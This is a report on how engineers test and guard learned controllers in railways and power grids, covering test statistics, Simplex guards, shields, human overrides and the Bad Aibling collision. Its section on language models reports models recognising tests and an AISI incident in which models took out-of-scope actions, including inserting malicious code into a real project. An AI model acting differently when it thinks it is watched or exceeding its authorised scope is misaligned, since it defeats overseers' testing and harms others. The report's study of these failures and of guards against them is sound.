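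A utility could restore part of the list by having ordinary logic arm the agent only in specified conditions, such as when a particular line is out of service. Reviewers could then check those conditions in the usual way. But the utility may have wanted the agent to respond to emergencies that nobody had foreseen, and the agent could no longer do that.

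## What testing can show about rare failures

A year of operation without an accident is some evidence that a system is safe. An assessor can use statistics to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from such a record, without knowing how the system works internally. This makes testing attractive for learned models, because an assessor can learn little from reading their code.

### How long a clean run has to be

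Suppose a system fails dangerously at a constant rate of p per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

e^(−p × t)

When p × t is 3, this chance is about 5 percent, so a system with a failure rate of p or worse would get through 3/p hours without a failure at most one time in twenty. Assessors who see such a run say they are 95 percent confident that the rate is below p. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) shows that 99 percent confidence requires 4.6/p hours without a failure. The table applies the 95 percent rule to a fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 6,000 hours a year.

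| Failures per hour to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 18 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 6 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 5 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 50 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 500 years |

A single train would have to run non-stop for about 340,000 years to demonstrate the failure rate in the last row, which is the European target for functions whose failure could directly cause a catastrophe. If one failure occurs during testing and the engineers don't change the software, the amount of testing required rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

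A dispatch agent that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. If all of them are right, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/105,120 on its error rate, or about 3 in 100,000. An error rate at that bound would mean an average of three wrong decisions a year.

The rule depends on several assumptions:

- Failures are independent, so a good or bad hour does not affect the next one.
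- The software stays the same throughout the test and afterwards.
- The test contains the same mix of situations as real service.
- The testers notice every failure.

Ladkin and Littlewood describe a case where the mix of situations mattered. A developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals at all. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Tests with good reception could have missed this dependence, no matter how many hours the program ran without failing.

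### The limits described in 1993

In 1993 two papers argued that no practical amount of testing could confirm failure rates as low as some industries required. In urban railways, for example, a safety processor had to fail less than once in 10¹² hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a NASA-style requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies of the system on test, engineers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. They also examined the shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take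 about 340,000 years.

Testing tends to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run can give confidence that it hasn't.

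They also calculated what a clean run says about the future. For someone who starts with no opinion about the system, the chance that it survives another s hours after t clean ones is

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of 1,000 more, but only about one chance in a thousand of a million more.

Another shortcut is to test several different programs moderately well and combine their outputs by voting. This works if their mistakes are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Two networks trained to spot people on the track would probably both have trouble detecting someone half hidden in fog.

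Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time, and dispatch might qualify. If a computer could run and check one decision every tenth of a second, it would get through 3 million decisions, or more than 28 years of dispatch, in three and a half days. Finding no errors would support an upper limit of one error per million decisions. But the testers would need 3 million realistic cases and a reliable way to judge each answer. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) likewise argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their return to the subject, that as computing gets cheaper, the main doubts shift to the test equipment and the method for judging answers. What engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence available, and Littlewood and Strigini reject the common reading that their earlier work set a fixed numerical limit.

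Some software may still achieve very low failure rates. *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, a railway signalling paper, cites an analysis of US aviation records suggesting that some critical software failed less than once in 10 million hours. But such studies are rare, and this one relied on records of aircraft already in service, whereas the 1993 papers were about what anyone can know before approving a system.

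### Starting with other evidence

Assessors usually have some opinion of a system before they see test results. Bayesian statistics combines the evidence behind that opinion, such as the quality of the design, with the results. A convenient assumption about the earlier evidence can make the answer too optimistic. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this risk by requiring only one or two beliefs from the assessor and assuming the worst case that fits them.

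*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how the amount of testing a self-driving car needs depends on the assessor's prior confidence in it. The ordinary rule requires 275 million miles without a death to support the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90 percent sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human needs only 69 million, while one who is 10 percent sure needs 476 million.

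The calculation is fairly simple. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the system is far better than the claimed rate p. In the worst case, if it is not far better, it is only just too dangerous, which makes it as hard as possible to expose. Each clean mile makes that possibility a little less likely, and the assessor reaches 95 percent confidence (odds of 19 to 1) after about

ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / p

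miles. If θ is 0.95, the answer is zero, because the assessor was sure enough before the test began. For the fleet of trains, a θ of 0.9 would cut 500 years to about 125.

The method helps, but at the strictest targets nearly all the confidence must come from sources other than testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting it from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify in the usual way. A strong belief about the learned part is harder to justify. Railways offer little service history to draw on either. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they do not currently use AI where the higher safety integrity levels are essential. The method can also be much stricter than the classical calculation. In an example with 43 deaths, it required 79 billion miles instead of 5 billion.

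Operators can also start with a small deployment. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes an approach that Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping". A company puts a few vehicles into service, which limits the harm if its safety claim is wrong, and adds more as they accumulate miles without incident. Ten trains would do a hundredth of the damage that a thousand trains with the same fault would do in the same time, but they would also produce evidence a hundred times more slowly.

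### Proven in use

A supplier may argue that a product is safe because customers have used it for years without trouble, which engineers call a proven-in-use argument. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) reports that the 2003 edition of EN 50129 recommended, for SIL 3 and SIL 4, a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience with different equipment. By the 3/p rule, a million hours without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the band for SIL 1. The recommendation also included a safety analysis and a record of even minor changes, so operating hours alone were never meant to be enough.

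Schäbe, of the assessment company TÜV Rheinland, and Braband, of Siemens, say that such an argument needs records of all failures and all operating time. The old and new environments must be similar, and a product usually counts as a different one after a bug fix. Their example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4. By their count, the unit had worked on 116 missions. Ariane 5 gained sideways speed much faster, so a number became too large for the software to convert, and both the main and backup computers crashed on the first flight in 1996.

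Schäbe and Braband allow the new surroundings to match the old ones approximately. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs must be identical. They imagine a program with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's records exclude maintenance, so they show no failures. In the new application, that combination occasionally occurs in normal service, and the program stops doing its job.

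The stricter view seems right for very low failure rates. If the new application produces an input that causes failure once every million hours, the failure rate cannot be below 10⁻⁶ per hour, however closely everything else matches. That difference would hardly matter if the requirement were only 10⁻⁴ per hour.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, a new controller receives live measurements and makes decisions that are not carried out. The existing system keeps running the equipment, and engineers compare its decisions with the new controller's. This gives the new controller real inputs at almost no risk, and a large fleet can collect those inputs quickly.

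Shadow testing works well for an obstacle detector because the detector's report does not change what is on the track. Engineers can check the recording later to see whether a person was there. For an agent that acts, they often cannot observe what would have happened if its choice had been carried out. Suppose a shadow agent would have kept 500 MW of reserve where the dispatch engine kept 1,000 MW. If no power station failed that day, both choices look safe and the agent's looks cheaper.

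*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a similar problem with a monitor that can make a self-driving car brake. If the car brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may or may not have been necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on how they model the other road users. The paper also shows that records need to distinguish false alarms from missed dangers, because an assessor who knows only that the monitor failed can end up too optimistic even when trying to be cautious.

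Like a replay of old dispatch cases, shadow running also tests only one decision at a time.

### The assumptions applied to a learned agent

**The mix of inputs changes.** New solar farms, new trains and unusual weather put an agent in situations that were rare or absent during the test. The way people use a system changes too. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence within eight seconds, and operators needed practice to type that fast. The machine's early record therefore came from users who were too slow to trigger the fault. Conventional software has this problem too, but an assessor can search its code for inputs it handles badly.

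Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of an old software version's record carries over to a new one. If the old version has completed 69 million miles without a failure, an assessor who is 99 percent sure that the new version is no worse needs another 19 million miles. An assessor who is only 80 percent sure needs 170 million, more than the old version needed. After engineers retrain an agent's network, 99 percent confidence that it is no worse would be hard to justify.

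**Failures cluster.** If a storm confuses a dispatch agent, it may get every decision wrong until the storm passes. The year's 105,120 decisions then amount to closer to 365 independent trials. A year without errors would put an upper bound of 3/365, or 0.8 percent, on the share of bad days, and each bad day could contain 288 wrong decisions.

Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that a long clean run can even count against a system if the test results might not be independent. In their example, an assessor starts out 75 percent sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. Clean tests raise the assessor's confidence at first. But if the assessor thinks there is any chance that the results are linked, confidence eventually falls, because a perfect record starts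 to suggest that the tests are too easy or that nobody is noticing the failures. This does not happen with a system simple enough that it may have no faults. Salako and Zhao do not expect self-driving software to meet that condition, and a large learned agent probably would not either.

**Similar inputs can produce different outputs.** An engineer who has loaded a bridge with 40 tonnes can assume that it will carry 30. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this reasoning does not work for software, because one combination of events can make it fail when similar ones do not. A neural network can also change its answer after a small change in a picture. The 3/p rule still holds, because it counts random samples from real service and does not require assumptions about the cases between them. But this unpredictability is a serious problem for a test team that picks a few hundred scenarios by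 hand and assumes the agent will handle everything in between.

### Language models that recognise a test

Agents built on large language models raise another problem, because some of these models show signs of recognising a test. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that, according to Anthropic, its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 often showed such signs. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found them in 41.1 percent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), describes more such signs than in the earlier model.

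OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should also consider the findings about whether the model recognises when it is being tested.

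Suppose a model passes 300 such tests without a failure, which supports an upper limit of 1 percent on its failure rate. If it recognised 41.1 percent of them as tests and behaved well in those only because it recognised them, the other 177 support a limit of 1.7 percent. The correction is modest, but testers can make it only if the model's written reasoning shows which tests it recognised. If the model can recognise a test without writing that it has, testers do not know which results to discard.

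An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that test results can be hard to interpret. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that on 28 July 2026, staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems during a routine cybersecurity test. The models had internet access, and AISI had turned off some safety filters. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope. These actions occurred in only 10 runs. If they had been independent, they would have been spread over about 18. Differences between the models may explain some of the clustering.

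In AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but it attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also stated more often that they were in a test. The lower attack rate alone therefore doesn't show whether they behave better in general or only when they treat the scenario as a test.

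These findings concern general-purpose language models and are not evidence that a small network turning voltages and power flows into switch settings can recognise a test. Such a network may still behave differently in a simulator, but the usual explanation is that the simulated measurements differ from real ones. Shadow running on live data would make a test harder for a language-model agent in a control room to recognise, though the agent might notice that its commands never have any effect.

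## Putting a simple certified guard around a complex controller

When nobody can show that a complex controller is safe, engineers can limit the harm from its mistakes by putting a guard around it, a simple, separately approved component that blocks or replaces unsafe commands. European railways rely on two such guards. The interlocking rejects unsafe route requests from traffic management software, and ETCS brakes the train if automatic train operation drives it too fast or too far.

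Cost is one reason for this split. According to a forum post at railML, which develops a common data format for railways, engineers keep interlockings as small as possible because the SIL 4 requirements are so strict. They leave everything else to the control layer above, where it is cheap to build.

### The braking check

A train travelling at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a needs a distance of v² / (2a) to stop. At 160 km/h, which is 44.4 metres per second, and a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², that is

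44.4² / (2 × 0.7) ≈ 1,410 m

If the train is still at full speed with 1,400 m left, no command can stop it in time, so the guard has to act earlier. Brakes also need time to build up force, and if that takes 3.5 seconds, the train covers another 156 m first. If the measured speed could be 3 percent too low, the guard's calculation has to use 165 km/h, which brings the total stopping distance to about 1,660 m.

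*Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), from the EU's railway agency (ERA), works through a similar case. A three-coach train with slightly better brakes is running at 160 km/h down a gentle slope towards a stopping point.

| Distance left | What ETCS does |
| --- | --- |
| 2,107 m | Tells the driver to start braking |
| 1,707 m | Begins to treat the train as too fast, and then sounds a warning |
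| 1,529 m | Commands the emergency brake |

In good conditions, this train's emergency brakes would stop it on level track about 800 m after reaching full force. ETCS assumes much weaker braking to allow for the slope, wet rails and variation between brakes. With these allowances, the brakes should perform worse than assumed on dry rails only once in 100 million emergency stops.

The calculation uses the train's speed, position, acceleration and brakes, as well as the track ahead. It works the same way whether a person, an ordinary program or a neural network is driving.

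It also relies on facts that ETCS does not check. ERA points out that the target of one failure per billion hours covers only commanding the brakes, not how well they work. The International Union of Railways (UIC) started its project *Emergency Brake Valves Performance on ERTMS Lines* because the requirements for the valves that ETCS uses did not guarantee that the brakes would come on as quickly as the calculation assumed. Trains might therefore take longer to stop than expected.

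### Safe states and recoverable states

The same idea applies to other machines. Let S be the set of safe states, which for the train are those in which it has not passed its stopping point. A train at 160 km/h with 1,000 m left is still in S, but it is about to pass that point. The guard therefore uses a smaller set, R, the states from which a fallback, such as the train's emergency brake, can keep the system in S.

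Suppose the controller proposes command u in state x, and f(x, u) is the state that would follow. The guard's rule is:

if f(x, u) is in R under every disturbance the designers planned for, carry out u; otherwise use the fallback

If the system starts in R, it never leaves S. Each accepted command leads to another state in R, and by definition the fallback can keep the system in S from any state in R. Like the proof for the toy junction, this argument proceeds one step at a time, and it doesn't depend on how the controller chose u.

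One version of this design, called Simplex, has a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the inventors of Simplex wanted to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update them while the systems were running. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. It has a complex main flight controller and a second one, based on the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

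*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller does not have to do everything the main one does. An emergency brake, for example, cannot run a timetable. But in traditional Simplex, the safe controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), which adds a way to switch back. A railway would need this too, or a single false alarm would take the main controller out of service.

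Engineers disagree about how much they must prove about the fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches. In the first, engineers thoroughly verify the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic in advance. In the second, the system checks during operation that a safe way out exists, and stores the latest one in case the next check fails. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) took the second approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. In their case study, modelled groups of F-16 aircraft provably avoided collisions even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes produced unsafe commands.

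### A shield for an agent that learns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using numerical rewards for good results. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) put a guard, called a shield, around such an agent during and after training. A computer generates the shield from a written safety rule and a rough model of the agent's surroundings.

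One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and the outflow may be zero. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Suppose the tank holds 95 litres and the agent opens the valve. A second later the tank holds at most 97, so a guard that looked only one second ahead would allow this. But the valve must stay open for two more seconds, and the level could reach 101. The guard therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

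The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or it can wait for the agent to choose and replace an unsafe choice. If it replaces choices, the agent may never learn to avoid the unsafe ones, because the shield keeps them from causing harm. Alshiekh and colleagues considered punishing the agent for each unsafe choice, but found that even this does not guarantee that the trained agent will avoid them. The shield therefore has to stay on after training. An assessor would have to approve the agent and its shield together, and that approval would not cover the agent if an operator later switched the shield off.

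The rough model also has to be right. If a burst pipe let in 5 litres per second, the tank could overflow even though the shield was working as designed.

### Making a learned result checkable

ETCS can check a train's speed because it takes its own speed measurements. But if a neural network outputs "track clear" and no other component monitors the track, a guard can check little more than whether the message is in the right format.

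One remedy is to give the guard its own sensors, but Jackson and colleagues argue that for self-driving cars this brings three goals into conflict. The guard should be simple enough to verify, avoid stopping the car for no reason, and catch real dangers in most conditions. In snow, a guard that brakes whenever a laser scanner returns a few readings from something close will stop for snowflakes, but one that waits for many such readings may miss a motorcycle. Telling snowflakes from a motorcycle takes complex software, which is hard to verify.

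They propose that the main controller supply evidence with each command. In their laser example, the controller removes the readings caused by snowflakes and passes on the rest, which carry the sensor's digital signature so that the controller cannot alter them. The guard then checks that every reading comes from beyond the stopping distance, and that the readings are close enough together to leave no room for an obstacle above a certain size. If the controller wrongly removes the readings from a real obstacle, it leaves a gap, and the guard rejects the evidence.

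Jackson and colleagues tested such a guard on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The guard took 32 lines of code, which they proved correct by hand, compared with 2,162 lines for the controller and its libraries. It cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it can miss a tall, very thin object.

ClearSy's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), a post from January, brings this idea to railways. ClearSy did the work for the International Union of Railways, whose director of operations and safety presented the details in Beijing in July 2025 (Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*). The system estimates how much free track lies ahead:

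1. A neural network finds the track in an image from one camera and proposes a path along it.
2. A safety controller, which contains no machine learning, looks for the edges of the rails along that path in an image from a second camera.
3. The controller checks that the two lines could be rails 1,435 mm apart, with realistic curves and slopes.
4. It calculates how far the path extends and reports that distance, or zero if there is no free track.

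The controller must never report more free track than there is. ClearSy argues that safety then depends only on the controller, so nobody has to explain how the network works. A bad path from the network should fail the checks, and the train would brake unnecessarily.

So far this is a proof of concept. The network learned from 650 images made with a train simulator game and reached about 90 percent accuracy. Henon says the cameras had no zoom, which made the distances inaccurate, and that a real system would combine several kinds of sensor. The equipment would also have to be much better. At 160 km/h the controller has to confirm at least 1,410 m of free track. In an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, rails at that distance are less than two pixels apart.

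The safety argument also assumes that only free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart. A car stuck on a crossing would hide the rails, so the controller should detect it. But a person lying between the rails might leave both visible, and so might a load hanging over the track from a lorry. Proving mathematically that the controller's code is correct would not help, because the mistake would be in the assumption about what images of free track look like. Still, assessors can examine and test that one assumption far more easily than the network's millions of numbers.

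### Safe steps that lead to a dead end

An interlocking will set routes that make no operational sense. The railML post notes that it lets a signaller bring traffic to a complete standstill, because stopped trains are safe. Suppose a single-track line has a passing loop with two tracks. Software sends an eastbound train into each of them, then lets a westbound train onto the single track ahead of them. Each route was free when the software requested it, so the interlocking accepted all three. The eastbound trains now cannot leave the loop and the westbound train cannot enter it, so one of the trains has to reverse.

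The same kind of mistake is dangerous on a grid. Suppose the largest power station produces 1,000 MW and the grid has 1,500 MW of fast reserve. To avoid starting an expensive plant, an agent issues six commands that each use up 100 MW of reserve. Every command keeps the lines within their limits, so a guard that checks only line limits accepts them all. The six commands leave 900 MW of reserve, so if the largest station fails, the grid will be 100 MW short.

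The guard could prevent this by treating reserve as part of the state and refusing the sixth command. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar guard for cars, which checks whether a command would still let the car reach its later checkpoints within its remaining budget. Most guards look mainly at immediate dangers such as collisions. But each such rule about later consequences makes the guard larger and harder to verify. Railways can leave gridlock to the traffic software because gridlock endangers nobody directly, but a guard on a grid would have to include the reserve rule.

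### Intervening too often

Strict guards waste capacity. Engineers at AŽD, a Czech signalling supplier, found that ETCS could brake a train that was already slowing down enough to stop 30 m before its target. AŽD's *ETCS Braking curves* (2024) attributes this to two assumptions in the calculation: that the train keeps its speed or accelerates until the emergency brake takes hold, and that the brake always takes the same time to build up.

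In a simplified example, a train at 60 km/h is slowing at 0.7 m/s². It will stop in 198 m and has 228 m left. The guard calculates the stopping distance as if the train will continue at 60 km/h for 3.5 seconds and then slow at 0.7 m/s². The result is 257 m, so the guard commands the emergency brake.

Railways can get around this by letting a train creep up to the stopping point under reduced supervision, or by letting the driver override the stopping point. According to AŽD, both leave more responsibility with the driver, so a less restrictive calculation would probably improve safety as well as capacity. The ETCS specification issued with the EU's 2023 rules still used the old calculation.

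A learned driver rewarded for punctuality would probably run close to the limits and trigger more of these interventions, unless its training also penalised them. Evidence-based guards can also raise false alarms because, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, a bug in the main controller can produce poor evidence for a safe action, and the guard will then block it.

### Guards on a grid

Relays are the nearest thing a grid has to train protection, but each one protects a single piece of equipment, and disconnecting an overloaded line can overload neighbouring lines. A guard for the whole grid has to predict how a command will change power flows everywhere. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) builds a small guard of this kind for agents based on language models. The agent can propose only a few types of command, such as opening a line or changing a generator's output. The guard calculates the resulting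 power flows and blocks the command if it would overload a line, break a generator's limits, split the grid or cut off too many customers. It then refers the matter to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

Rafy tested the guard on a standard model grid with 14 connection points. A random program made the proposals in place of a real language model, as if an attacker had planted instructions in the documents the agent reads. In 500 trials it proposed 421 unsafe commands. A filter that looked for suspicious phrases let 210 of them through, and the guard let none through. This result shows only that the guard works as written, because Rafy used the guard's own model to decide which commands were unsafe.

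In a more informative test, Rafy gave the guard wrong data. The table shows what share of the unsafe commands it accepted.

| Error in the guard's data | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual loads differ by up to this much, in either direction | 1.94% | 4.02% | 5.63% |
| Every line's actual limit is lower by this much | 10.24% | 16.85% | 30.09% |

Errors in the loads partly cancel out, but errors in the limits don't, because they are all in the same direction. If the guard's data list a line's limit as 500 MW when the true limit is 400 MW, the guard will accept a command that puts 450 MW on that line. A safety margin would catch more of these cases but would also block more good commands. The test used a simplified calculation that ignores voltage, and it covered only single commands, so it doesn't show how the guard would handle sequences like the one that used up the reserve.

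Rafy's guarantee also requires every command to pass through the guard, so the agent must have no direct access to the equipment. A language-model agent with general access to the control-room network would not meet that condition.

### A fallback that keeps the lights on

On a railway, the fallback is nearly always to stop. When Rafy's guard rejects a command, its fallback is to do nothing, which is safe only if the grid was already in a safe state. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a system that tests an agent's plan in a simulated copy of the grid and reverses the plan if it made things worse. That works well in a simulation, but on a real grid, reversing a command would not bring back a power station that had already tripped.

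*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a guard whose fallback is to do nothing. The agents controlled a simulated 14-point grid on which a line had just failed. The guard blocked any action that it predicted would load a line above 98 percent of its limit one step ahead. The results are averages over 20 runs of up to 200 steps each.

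| Agent | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions blocked per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple agent, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Simple agent with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level agent with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield helped the simple agent survive about three times as long, but lines still became overloaded. The shield could block actions that would worsen an overload, but doing nothing does not relieve an overload that a failed line has already caused. The two-level agent, which separates choosing a goal from carrying it out, did best, and the shield rarely intervened. That result was probably due mostly to the agent, though Malik does not report how it did in this test without the shield.

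On a larger grid with 118 connection points, every version survived all 200 steps, with or without a shield. The shield lowered the two-level agent's peak line loading from 98 to 87 percent, but the simple agent's peak was only 88 percent without one. The paper is a rough draft with few test runs, so its numbers are preliminary.

A better fallback would have to control the grid actively. Holding every generator at its last approved setting works for a few minutes at most. If demand is rising by 50 MW a minute, the grid will be 500 MW short after ten minutes, which the reserve will have to cover. The natural candidate is the existing dispatch engine, which would keep calculating in the background and take over when the guard rejected the agent's plan. The guard would have to check that each of the agent's commands leaves the grid in a state the engine can manage, with enough reserve and generators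 that can change their output quickly enough. The operator would also still have to pay to certify and maintain the old engine.

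## Who may override the automation, and what happens when they do

A safety function will eventually block something it should allow. For example, a broken track sensor can make the interlocking treat an empty section as occupied and hold a full train at a red signal. Both industries therefore let people stop an automatic function, take over its work, or bypass a safety function.

| | On a railway | On a grid | What still limits the harm |
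| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping | Staff stop a driverless train | The control room suspends automatic generation control | Interlocking and train protection, or governors and relays |
| Taking over | The driver switches off automatic train operation and drives | Staff send generators their own instructions instead of the dispatch engine's | The same |
| Setting aside | A signaller sends a train past a red signal, or a crew cuts out train protection | Staff disarm a remedial action scheme | Mostly the attention of the people involved |

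If a driver takes over from automatic train operation and drives badly, ETCS will still brake the train at the limit. But a driver who cuts out ETCS has to replace equipment designed to fail dangerously no more than once in a billion hours, and no human is that reliable. The rules for setting aside a safety function are therefore meant to reduce the harm from human mistakes, usually by slowing the train down.

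### What the procedures require

Suppose a broken sensor keeps the interlocking from setting a route, so ETCS gives the train no permission to proceed beyond its current limit. The signaller checks by other means that the track is free and orders the driver to pass the limit. The driver then selects "override" on the cab screen. Under the default ETCS settings, which each country can change, this works only when the train is standing still. For the next 60 seconds or 200 m, ETCS lets the train pass the limit but holds it to 30 km/h. After that the driver has to watch the track, and ETCS caps the speed at 40 km/h until the train receives a normal movement authority.

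A person can realistically stand in for the interlocking because the speed is low. With the braking figures used earlier, a train at 40 km/h stops in about 130 m, compared with nearly 1,600 m at 160 km/h. A driver can often see 130 m ahead. The override also ends by itself, so nobody has to remember to cancel it.

Germany's substitute signal, three white lights below or beside a red signal, has traditionally been much more permissive. The signaller presses two buttons, a counter records the use, and the train may pass the red signal. *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018), a report by the federal rail accident investigators (BEU), traces the signal's history. In 1943 the railway made it standard for the signal to work independently of the interlocking, and in 1948 it approved the signal for use at more places to keep traffic moving. BEU found that only Germany and Austria let signallers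 use such a signal freely without requiring the driver to proceed on sight or much more slowly.

On a grid, staff may have to suspend automatic generation control because its measurements are wrong. Suppose an area is exporting 400 MW over one line, exactly as scheduled, and the meter on that line fails and reads zero. With the frequency normal, the area control error becomes

0 − 400 = −400 MW

and the program orders 400 MW of extra generation that nobody needs. If staff suspend it, the power stations hold their last settings, which works for a few minutes at most, so someone soon has to send instructions by hand. Those instructions bypass the dispatch engine, so staff also have to check the line limits with other tools.

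As a last resort, the operator can disconnect customers, which is known as load shedding. This doesn't set aside any safety function, and it may save the rest of the grid. But the operator has to cause a definite blackout for some people to prevent a possible one for many more, which is a strong reason to wait for better information.

Operators also depart from the computed answer outside emergencies. Britain's system operator, NESO, publishes "skip rates", which measure how often its control room passes over a cheaper offer and uses a more expensive one. If batteries offer 100 megawatt-hours at a lower price than the gas plant that staff call on, and staff use only 40 of those megawatt-hours, the skip rate is 60 percent. Battery owners have complained about high rates for years. NESO says that a cheap battery may be behind a congested line, nearly empty, or needed as reserve. It also says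 that its older tools made it slow to instruct many small units one at a time, and in December 2023 it began using software that instructs them in bulk. A high skip rate can therefore result from good judgement or clumsy tools, and nobody can tell which without examining the individual decisions. The same would be true of statistics on how often operators reject a learned adviser's suggestions.

### Bad Aibling, February 2016

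On 9 February 2016, two passenger trains collided head-on on a single-track line in Bavaria. Eleven people died, and one of the seriously injured died two months later. BEU found that the interlocking had worked correctly throughout.

The trains were supposed to pass each other at Kolbermoor station. The signaller at Bad Aibling, who also controlled Kolbermoor, probably set the westbound train's route through Kolbermoor and onto the single track soon after 06:29, far too early, and then forgot about it. When he tried to clear the signal for the eastbound train at Bad Aibling, the interlocking blocked it because the line was already reserved for the other train. He thought this was a fault. At 06:43 he used the substitute signal to send the eastbound train past the red signal, and at 06:45 he did the same at the next signal. Also at 06:45, the westbound train left Kolbermoor on time, on a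 normal green signal.

The signaller realised his mistake and made an emergency call at 06:46:20. But his radio offered two emergency calls with similar names, and he chose the one that reached track workers and neighbouring signallers instead of drivers. The collision cut the power at 06:47:02. BEU concluded that the right call would have prevented the collision.

The prosecution concentrated on the online game the signaller had been playing on his phone. BEU could not determine whether he would have made the first mistake without it, and it identified several other weaknesses:

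- On the line west of Bad Aibling, the control panel showed a yellow strip when the signaller had authorised a train. On the line to Kolbermoor the strip stayed dark, and the one lamp near the signal he was trying to clear did not show the direction.
- A 1984 instruction called for direction controls on lines like this one. Arrows would then have shown which way trains could run, and the signaller would have had to press buttons to reverse the direction. Existing installations had to comply only as money allowed, and this one never did.
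- The rulebook explained what to do about each kind of fault, but not how to find out whether there was a fault at all.

*Sicherheitsempfehlungen der BEU nach dem Unfall von Bad Aibling* (Pachl, 2019) describes a Swiss rule that Germany has since copied. If a signal will not clear, the signaller must first assume that someone has missed a step or that traffic is in the way, and may treat the signal as faulty only after ruling out both. Since 2018, the first train sent past a red signal in this way must also run on sight.

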